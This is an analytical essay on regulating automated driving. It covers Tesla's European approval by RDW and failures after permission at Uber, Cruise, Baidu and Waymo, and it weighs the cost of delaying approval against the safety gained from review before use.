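Tesla has changed the product since April. Drivers can now set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. They must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers sooner. The new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, appears on the car's screen and in the manual.

The speed limit improves safety. In a 50 zone, the highest setting falls from 75 km/h to 55, and a car at 75 km/h has 86% more kinetic energy than at 55. The change is also awkward for RDW, which had tested the system for 18 months and approved the higher setting. Tesla asked for the change only after other governments had objected. RDW found that the new settings would not harm the car's performance and left the approval file as it was, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). RDW says it did not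 order the name change either.

This supports approval before sale when that approval needs broad agreement among governments. The exemption needed such agreement, so governments that disliked the speed setting could make Tesla change it. Under ordinary mutual recognition, RDW's certificate would have been enough, and Tesla would have had less reason to make the change.

The case provides much less evidence on whether examiners find faults that a maker has missed. Tesla deliberately offered the speed setting to drivers, so finding it didn't require 3,000 hours of testing. RDW may have found hidden faults during its review and made Tesla fix them, but it hasn't published a list. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the differences between the European and American software came from the Dutch tests, from the wording of the rules or from Tesla's own plans.

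### The maker and its examiner

Reuters published a second investigation in October, based on hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and authorities in seven countries. According to Schröder's summary, a Tesla employee told RDW in November 2024 that the company's leaders wanted vehicle tests to start by the end of the month and would judge the authority's goodwill by whether it met that date.

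Carmakers in Europe pay for their own reviews, and in April 2025 RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. Tesla called the sum extremely high and withheld payment until RDW itemised each employee's hours. It also refused to cover the travel costs of five examiners who were due to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW could adapt or reduce its work.

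RDW then offered to watch some tests remotely. It also agreed to tell Tesla about planned tests in advance and to give it the names of the safety drivers. These arrangements may be harmless, since an examiner can watch a braking test by video and some tests need preparation. A discussion about software updates is more worrying, because RDW indicated that it did not want to go deeply into the technical details and did not question Tesla's process for sending updates to cars. Updates can change the product after approval, so the process for sending them determines how long the original tests remain informative.

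RDW told Reuters that its contact with makers affected neither its independence nor the thoroughness of its reviews. The emails show that Tesla pressed RDW over time and cost and that RDW gave way on some points, but they don't show that RDW passed Tesla on a test it should have failed. Shavell's model compares the costs of regulation and liability, but it doesn't account for a company that tries to reduce the regulator's scrutiny.

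### What stayed secret

Outsiders can't check whether the concessions mattered, because RDW has not released its test data. RDW says makers share commercially sensitive information during approval, which limits what it can publish. Tesla had asked for a promise that its data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Kirkham and Mannes (2026) attributed the continuing secrecy to pressure from the company in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*. RDW also blacked out large parts of the emails it gave Reuters.

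RDW has presented its case to other governments and given their authorities information that the public doesn't have. That may be enough for a committee vote, but independent researchers cannot check the statistical comparison or find out what the driver monitoring missed.

RDW could publish some of the most useful facts without revealing much about how the software works. It could list the safety faults it found and note which ones Tesla already knew about. It could also define "relevant incident" and publish the monthly distances.

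### What early and late adopters could show

If Tesla's monthly reports were public, researchers could use the countries' different starting dates to compare similar Teslas with and without the system. They would need to count all the driving by each group, including kilometres driven with the system off. Drivers probably switch it on where the road is easy, so comparing kilometres with it on and off would make it look safer than it is.

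Counting all the driving would make the effect harder to detect. If drivers use the system for a quarter of their distance, and it prevents a fifth of crashes while it is on, their total crashes fall by only 5%. If cars without the system have one police-recorded crash every 800,000 km, each group would have to drive about 3.9 billion km for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. A group of 40,000 cars, each driving 12,000 km a year, would need about eight years. Adding Italy, France and Germany would shorten that considerably, but most countries that approved the system early have too few Teslas to help much.

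The system also changed during the rollout. Lithuanian drivers could choose the 50% speed setting for months, while Italy allowed the system only after Tesla had agreed to the lower limit. A simple comparison of early and late countries would mix the effects of the system and the speed setting. Countries that approved the system early may also have roads that suit the software better.

Attention would be easier to study, because warnings to inattentive drivers are much more common than crashes. In December 2026 some Dutch drivers have eight months' experience with the system, while Italian drivers have only a few weeks. Researchers could track how often drivers in each country receive warnings as they gain experience. Because the countries started in different months, they could separate the effect of experience from that of a software update that reached every country at once. If warnings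 became more frequent with experience in country after country, that would strongly support ETSC's fear of overreliance. Stable or falling rates would count against it, but only if the cameras reliably detected when drivers looked away.

A vote in favour on 15 December would not necessarily end the opportunity. According to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* (Loupia, 2026), Tesla would still choose when to activate the system in France and on which cars. Starting dates could therefore still differ, but Tesla would choose them and might begin where it expected the best results.

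## Failures after permission and how authorities responded

RDW has not said which faults it found in Tesla's system before certifying it. Faults that appear on public roads leave more evidence, because police attend, passengers film, and American makers must file dated reports. Four failures between 2018 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what authorities had checked beforehand, who noticed the problem and how long it took to stop the cars. They are also among the most serious and most widely reported, so they can't show how often failures follow permission.

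### Uber leaves California for Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test automated vehicles, and Uber refused to apply for one. It argued that state law covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, and that its cars could not. Makers of Level 2 systems still avoid stricter rules with much the same argument. California's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected Uber's argument and revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars a week after the service began. Uber then trucked its cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them.

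Arizona required no application for automated driving and did no testing of its own. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car was driving itself at about 44 mph along a wide road in Tempe when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across it where there was no crosswalk. The car hit and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate vehicles, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

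The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking for when Uber's system was driving, and the employee supervising the car had been looking at a phone.

The car had plenty of time to stop. At 44 mph a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. An examiner could probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon on a test track by pulling a dummy and a bicycle across the lane. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports review before use.

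The Uber crash is weaker evidence for the California testing permit that Uber had refused to get. The permit required insurance, trained test drivers and reports to the DMV, but no test of whether the software could recognise a pedestrian. Uber obtained one in March 2017, a year before the crash. The main effect of the permit dispute was that Uber moved testing to Arizona, which required even less.

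The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors, and recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. Uber stopped its tests in every city the day after the crash. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona a week later, on 26 March, and the company closed its operation there in May.

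### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, received permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

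Cruise already had permits from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. Neither agency ran its own driving tests, and few examiners would have thought to stage this sequence of events. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 0.5% chance of including one. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have had one between about five times a year and once every two years. An examiner could still have asked the more general question of how the car decides that it is safe to move after a collision.

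Cruise's staff met DMV officials the day after the crash. The DMV said the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

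Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to show it all but had trouble with their internet connection. The staff didn't tell the officials about the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it by then. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The DMV didn't see the full video until 11 days after the crash, and the suspension came 11 days later.

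The suspension applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state two days later. On 7 November, 36 days after the crash, it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision. It later paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. These payments totalled about $2.1 million, which is less than General Motors lost on Cruise in an average day of 2023.

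Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the crash wasn't the only reason. But a company deciding whether to be candid with the DMV would have had much more to fear from a suspension than from a fine.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

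On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan at about the same time, leaving some passengers stuck in fast-moving traffic. Baidu had around 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and the outage lasted about two hours, according to Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*. Reports linked at least three accidents to the outage, and emergency systems inside the cars reportedly did not work properly. Police thought a system fault was the likely cause. Baidu's robotaxi service mentioned "network issues" but did not explain further at the time.

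Chinese cities grant permission largely based on how far and how long vehicles have driven in tests. Those totals are poor evidence about faults in something the cars share, such as a network connection or a central server. If one such fault can stop 100 cars, 100 cars driving for a day test the shared system for only one day, however many miles they cover. Even if a service has run for 1,000 days without an outage, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as about one a year. An examiner could learn more by deliberately cutting the connection and watching what the cars do.

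The authorities' response extended beyond Baidu, the company responsible. Three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told them to review their own safety monitoring. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the government had also stopped issuing new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running, but no company could add robotaxis, begin a new test project or enter another city. The authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan while they investigated. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported the freeze on 29 April, so the authorities imposed it at most 29 days after the outage.

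Cities started granting permits again after the safety review, and Xpeng got its licence in Guangzhou in October. The government didn't announce the freeze or its terms, so outsiders can't tell what a city had to demonstrate before it could resume granting permits. It's also unclear how closely such freezes are tied to safety. Smy attributes an earlier freeze, which lasted several months from late 2024, to a stoppage of Baidu's cars, whereas The Star attributes it to protests in Wuhan by people who feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

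### Waymo's cars enter freeway work zones

Waymo tested its cars on freeways with employees as passengers for well over a year before offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It also uses closed courses and phased road tests before it expands (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's DMV, which has to approve where the cars may operate, approved a large extension on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*).

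On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway work zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The next day a Waymo safety committee began reviewing the incidents, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered work zones by driving between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one. The software had failed to recognise the work zone or had given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

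Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had withdrawn freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The company told Quartz (2026) that it had done so voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators. On 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver.

NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates Waymo's recall report to 12 June. Waymo therefore met the deadline of five working days, but that deadline runs from the company's own decision, which came 58 days after the first incident.

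The repair made the software better at recognising work zones, prioritised them over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures earlier and letting remote staff help more if a car entered one. All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, and public freeway rides started to return a month later, according to *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026).

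Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter wrote in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of the encounter spread widely online.

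The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because work zones contain workers and equipment (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The cars had kept entering work zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions", a DMV spokesperson told Popa (*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). The order restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo could still test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel.

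The DMV was using its power, gained in April, to restrict permits. Waymo could therefore keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two days later it filed two recalls, which Rivers says covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had not finished a repair for the problem with closed freeway lanes, so its interim remedy, still in place on 30 November, was to keep the cars off freeways.

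The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer and collided with something. Waymo finished the repair on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so the problem would not have appeared in crash statistics. Yet a single car entering an occupied work zone at speed could kill several people.

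### How fast and how far

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Baidu, 2026 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beforehand | Nothing in Arizona | Company's evidence, for two state permits | Distance and hours in city trials | Company's evidence, for state permits |
| Could the check have caught the fault? | There was none; a simple track test probably would have | Very unlikely | Unlikely, if it tested cars one at a time | Only by trying many kinds of closure |
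| Who found out | Police at the scene | DMV, through another agency | Passengers and police | Waymo; a bystander's video in November |
| Days until the authority acted | 8 | 22 | At most 29 | 6, from the incident of 5 November |
| Reach of the official action | Arizona | California | Baidu in Wuhan; new permits throughout China | California freeways |
| What the company did elsewhere | Stopped all tests after 1 day | Stopped all driverless cars after 24 days | Continued in other cities | Paused all freeway rides within 12 days |

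The counts for Uber, Cruise and Baidu start on the day of the failure. The DMV took 41 days to respond to Waymo's failures, counting from the first closed-lane incident in October, but that starting date is less certain because it isn't clear when the DMV learned about the earlier incidents.

In the two Californian cases, the DMV acted 14 days before Cruise filed a recall and eight days before Waymo did. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November. At that rate, eight more days of freeway driving would have led to about two more incidents. The comparison is a little unfair, because a permit order only has to stop the cars, while a recall is supposed to repair them. Waymo's November recall came fairly quickly partly because it included no repair.

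The companies responded fastest. Uber stopped its tests the next day, and in May Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area incidents. An authority with strong powers is most useful when a company doesn't want to stop or doesn't say what happened.

California also has a quicker way to respond to emergencies. The California DMV says the April rules require automated vehicles to avoid or leave any area covered by a public safety order. Such an order could keep robotaxis away from a fire, but it would not have helped in Wuhan, where the cars couldn't move.

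### One authority's reach beyond its borders

California's orders against Cruise and Waymo also affected service in states that had issued no orders. Each company used much the same software everywhere, so continuing service in other states would have been hard to defend if someone had been hurt.

In 2016, by contrast, Uber moved its cars to Arizona after California's DMV took enforcement action. The outcome may have differed because the DMV had objected to a missing permit and had not identified a fault, so Uber had nothing to repair before driving elsewhere. A company with only test cars can also move much more easily than one with thousands of customers and a public reputation in several cities.

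These cases show how comparisons between places can mislead. In late November 2026, driverless Waymos were not entering work zones on Arizona's freeways, probably because Waymo was following a California order nationwide. A researcher who looked at Arizona might credit that state's rules instead. China's freeze stopped fleet growth everywhere in the country at once, so no Chinese city with robotaxis could serve as an unaffected comparison.

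### Repairs that don't hold

Waymo's experience shows that a company can repair its whole fleet quickly, as defenders of recalls emphasise, without preventing further incidents. Waymo installed its June software on every driverless car within two weeks, but cars were entering closed lanes again about two months after the public rides returned. The repair may have made such incidents rarer, but nobody outside Waymo can tell, because the company hasn't published how far its cars drove on freeways in each period.

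In a second example, Waymo recalled software in December 2025 that could let its cars pass a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the affected versions as those released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November. The fault may therefore have arrived in an update that an approval of the previous version would not have covered. Waymo's monitoring found one case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign.

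In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the repair had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair. Floods may be a third example. SFist reported that Waymo suspended service in four southern cities in May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, two weeks after a recall for that problem.

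These repairs are difficult partly because road closures, buses and floods vary so much. Replacing a faulty brake part removes one cause of failure, but updating software to recognise the ramp signs it mishandled in Phoenix doesn't ensure that it will respond correctly to cones in Burlingame or a line of police cars on Interstate 280. An engineer can confirm that the car now handles the recorded incidents, but has to judge how well it will handle closures nobody has recorded.

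NHTSA doesn't have to test a repair before a company installs it. That makes sense when testing would keep a known danger on the road for longer, but less sense once the company has stopped the risky activity, because the public then loses only some convenience while an outsider checks the repair.

### What authorities depend on companies to tell them

The DMV took 11 days to act after seeing Cruise's full video. It might well have acted sooner if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash relied on Uber's data and cooperation. Nearly everything public about Waymo's spring incidents comes from the company's own recall report. Someone outside the company will usually notice a death or a blocked street, but if a robotaxi drives through an empty work zone at night, the only record may be in its own logs.

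A regulator therefore has to make honesty worthwhile. If it responds to every report with a broad ban, companies have a reason to define incidents narrowly or delay their reports. If concealment costs no more than the $2.1 million that Cruise paid, a large company may decide to risk it. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits but only barred Waymo, which says it reported its earlier incidents itself, from freeways. Cruise's case also involved a serious injury, so disclosure doesn't explain all of the difference, but other companies have probably noticed it.

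### Rival readings

People who favour approval before sale can point to Uber, whose software had a basic flaw. The company had switched off a backup, leaving one distracted employee as the only protection. They can also argue that California's permits didn't really test pre-sale approval, because officials reviewed what companies submitted and didn't try to make the cars fail. Closed lanes are common on freeways, and an examiner who set out cones, signs and police cars in dozens of arrangements might have found the cars' weakness in handling them before any passenger took a freeway ride.

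Supporters of learning in use would answer that the right test looks obvious only in hindsight. Waymo presumably knew that freeways have work zones and had long tested on freeways, yet it still missed these arrangements. The Cruise crash was even more unusual. If Waymo's cars drove 10 million freeway miles between November 2025 and May 2026, their 13 recorded incidents would amount to one every 770,000 miles, and a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 6% chance of encountering one. The incidents fell on only three days, and if each day's incidents had a single cause, the chance would be nearer 1.5%.

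Waymo found most of the incidents in 2026, reported them and stopped before anyone was hurt, so on this reading the system worked tolerably well. But the lack of injuries is hard to credit to the system. Cars entered closed lanes at least 24 times that year, exposing workers to a risk they hadn't agreed to, and whether one was standing in the way depended partly on luck.

The Wuhan failure doesn't fully support either side. A review could have required Baidu's cars to clear the road safely after losing their connection, but tests of individual cars wouldn't have shown that 100 could lose it at once. A cap on fleet size would have limited the number of blocked streets whatever the cause, which supports issuing permits in stages.

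The two sides have the most to disagree about when a company wants to resume service. In July Waymo resumed freeway rides after a repair that it had designed and judged adequate itself. This time California wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date. If Waymo returns on those terms and the incidents stop, the case for outside review of repairs will be stronger, although the same engineers might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

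## What waiting for approval costs

While California keeps Waymo off its freeways, people drive many of the same journeys themselves, and some of them crash. If the software would have crashed less often, the extra crashes have to be weighed against the protection that the ban gives road workers. Countries that don't yet allow driverless taxis face the same trade-off on a larger scale.

### Where driverless taxis run

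By late 2026 the United States and China had thousands of robotaxis, while the EU, Britain and Japan had hardly any without a person at the wheel. In the table below, Waymo's fleet size comes from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), its cities from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and its trips from *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs). The figures for China and Zagreb come from Pony AI's stock exchange filing *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and the business site 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026).

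| Place | Driverless passenger service | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Paid and open to the public | Waymo: about 4,000 cars, 15 cities, 500,000 paid trips a week in March |
| China | Paid, in many cities | Pony AI: 2,768 robotaxis; Baidu: service in 30 cities |
| Gulf | Paid, in Abu Dhabi since November 2025 | WeRide, one of the operators: over 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries |
| European Union | Trial with invited riders in Zagreb since September | Thousands of trips since April, including those with a person on board |
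| Britain | None by mid-September | Supervised rides in London since 3 September |
| Japan | Planned for Tokyo in 2027 | About 100 cars planned |

The Chinese companies' totals include vehicles abroad, so adding them up would not give a figure for China. They may also include cars that still carry a safety officer. California's official count is much better. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

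California also has the strictest rules of any state where Waymo has a large service. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together about half of the fleet. Phoenix had more than 500, although Waymo's driverless service started there years earlier. Staged permits delayed Waymo in California but did not keep it from building its largest business there.

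### Delay that rules did not cause

Some governments permitted driverless vehicles years before any company operated them there on a large scale. Florida stopped requiring a human operator in 2019, and Waymo opened in Miami in early 2026. Georgia's law dates from 2017, but the public could not ride in a driverless Waymo in Atlanta until 2025. Japan has issued permits for Level 4 services since 2023. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but in August 2026 Waymo was only about to start mapping streets there, with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

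Money explains part of this. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Pony AI and WeRide were also growing fast and losing money, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). A company that loses money as it grows can't open everywhere at once, so it picks the places where it expects the best return.

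A robotaxi saves the cost of a driver, so high wages and fares make a city more attractive to operators. Pony AI told investors that its European expansion focuses on places with high fares, such as London and Manchester. A shortage of drivers is one reason for the Tokyo project, according to *Tokyo is set to become the first Japanese city with self-driving taxis* (Teeling, 2026). But high wages can't be essential, because Abu Dhabi got robotaxis early despite having plenty of low-paid drivers. A local robotaxi maker can't be essential either, because Abu Dhabi had none and invited foreign ones, though having one probably helped San Francisco and the Chinese cities.

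Software that has learned to drive in Phoenix would need more work in Tokyo or London, even if both cities had Arizona's laws, because driving conditions there are different. Tokyo's streets are much narrower than American ones, and Japan drives on the left (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*). London's streets follow a medieval layout and are full of buses, cyclists and people who cross wherever they like (The Irish Times, 2026, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets*).

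Approval does seem to be delaying Waymo's London launch. Waymo planned to start commercial service there in September 2026, the same month it opened in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas within a fortnight. Before it could start in London, a national agency had to list the vehicle as safe to drive itself there, a second agency had to issue a permit, and Transport for London had to consent. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, found that none of the three had happened by late August. Transport for London's strategy director had said in July that it was in no rush to publish its guidelines.

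The permit scheme had been open only since 15 May, and no operator in London had completed its first stage by 4 September (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve started without a permit by using ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the seat. An Uber executive told the Associated Press that it was unclear how long approval to remove the driver would take (*Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Besides crashes, London is considering congestion, accessibility and emergency services, which the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes among the criteria for consent.

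San Diego shows more clearly how long an approval can delay a launch. California's DMV approved a large extension of Waymo's territory on 21 November 2025. The Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion, including San Diego, in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there about two weeks later. Waiting for the second approval therefore delayed the launch by at most nine months, and by less if Waymo would not have been ready in November.

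A missing rule can slow a company as much as a strict one. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* says Waymo can go from mapping a city to charging for rides within months, but moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

### Mercedes had permission but few customers

Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, shows that approval alone can achieve little. Germany's vehicle authority approved it in December 2021, the first such approval under UN Regulation 157, and German customers could order it from May 2022. Nevada accepted the company's declaration in January 2023, and California issued a permit that June.

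The early version worked only on suitable motorways, in daylight and good weather, with another car ahead, at up to 60 km/h in Germany and 40 mph in the United States. In practice, drivers could use it in traffic jams, where they could watch a film while the car drove. American customers paid $2,500 a year. Someone who spent half an hour a week in such traffic would have paid about $96 for each hour of not having to watch the road.

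UN rules explain only some of these limits. Regulation 157's speed cap rose from 60 to 130 km/h in January 2023, but Mercedes did not get approval for 95 km/h until December 2024. Mercedes also chose a 40 mph limit in Nevada, where no UN cap applied. Under any rules, engineers would have had to make a faster car detect hazards further ahead and give a distracted person enough time to take over.

The system was also expensive to build, because a car that can't rely on its driver needs extra sensors and backup steering and brakes. A Level 2 system doesn't need much of that equipment, works on far more roads, and leaves the driver responsible for a crash. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that demand had been modest and costs high. By then Mercedes had paused Drive Pilot in favour of a Level 2 system.

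A researcher who treated Level 3 driving in Germany as starting with its approval would be studying several years in which hardly anyone used it. If the crash rate stayed the same over that period, the researcher couldn't tell from it whether the system was safe or whether the German review was any good.

### Forgone miles times the difference in harm

The basic calculation of what a delay costs is short:

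*cost of delay = M × (h − s)*

*M* is the distance the system would have driven during the delay, *h* is the harm human drivers cause per mile, and *s* is the harm the system causes per mile. If *s* is greater than *h*, the cost is negative, which means the delay prevented harm.

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Over its whole record, its injury crash rate works out to about 0.7 per million miles, compared with about 3.8 for the company's human-driver benchmark. Here is how a three-month delay for a fleet of that size would change the number of injury crashes, depending on how well its software drives.

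| System's injury crash rate | Crashes by the system | Crashes by people over the same distance | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Waymo's | 35 | 190 | 155 |
| 10% below human drivers | 171 | 190 | 19 |
| Equal to human drivers | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Twice that of human drivers | 380 | 190 | −190 |

People who agree on the formula can still disagree about whether delay helps or harms, because the sign of the result depends on *s*, which the review is supposed to determine. Waymo's supporters can estimate *s* from 271 million miles of driving. Nobody has that figure yet for a new company, or for Waymo's first year in a city unlike any it has served.

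The other two terms are less certain than they look. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider on board, so carrying someone one mile took about 1.9 miles of driving. If those riders would otherwise have driven themselves, 50 million robotaxi miles replace only about 26 million miles of human driving. Human drivers would have had about 99 injury crashes over that distance, so the estimate of extra injury crashes from the delay falls from 155 to 64. It would be lower still if some riders would otherwise have taken a bus, and closer to 155 if they would have taken ordinary taxis, which also drive some miles without passengers.

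*M* also depends on what happens after the launch. If Waymo had started in San Diego nine months earlier with 50 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, they would have covered about 1.9 million miles in that time. At the crash rates from Los Angeles, that would have prevented about three injury crashes. But if the company can't catch up, a late start may also delay every later stage of growth. Once a service has reached 1,000 cars, being nine months behind means 37.5 million fewer miles and about 61 more injury crashes.

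The formula also leaves out the reason for waiting: a review might stop a bad system. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and an authority thinks a new system has an 80% chance of causing 2 and a 20% chance of causing 8. Its fleet would drive 10 million miles a quarter. If the system is good, 20 crashes that it would have prevented happen during a three-month review. Given the 80% chance that it is good, the expected number is 16.

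Without a review, a bad system would add 40 crashes a quarter until someone stopped it. If a system has a 20% chance of being bad and the review would catch half of all bad systems, the review prevents an expected 4 crashes (20% × 50% × 40) for each quarter that a bad system would otherwise have stayed on the road. It therefore prevents more crashes than the delay causes only if the authority would have needed more than a year to notice the problem and act.

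In the Uber, Cruise, Baidu and Waymo cases, authorities acted within weeks, which counts against long reviews. But those failures were conspicuous, and a system that crashed twice as often as human drivers could stay on the road much longer in a state where companies don't publish their mileage.

### RAND's case against waiting for near-perfect cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, gives the best-known estimate of the harm from waiting. It compares three policies for the United States, which would allow automated vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

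Kalra and Groves's model estimates each year's road deaths by multiplying the miles people drive by the human death rate, doing the same for automated vehicles, and adding the two. In the model, automated vehicles gradually take over more of the driving, and their death rate falls as the software improves. The software can improve faster once the vehicles are in use, because companies learn from their performance on the road. Nobody knew how quickly any of this would happen, so Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how fast people adopt the vehicles, how safe the software eventually becomes, and how much safer human driving gets.

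In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives in any of them. The results ranged from similar death tolls to more than half a million additional deaths under the stricter policies.

Much of this result follows from assuming that the first vehicles are already safer than people and keep improving. *h − s* is then positive from the first day, and waiting is better only if it leads to better vehicles or much faster adoption later. The model is more useful for showing how large the loss from waiting could be. It can also be used to answer people who would reject a vehicle merely because it still kills someone, a common reaction to a robotaxi crash.

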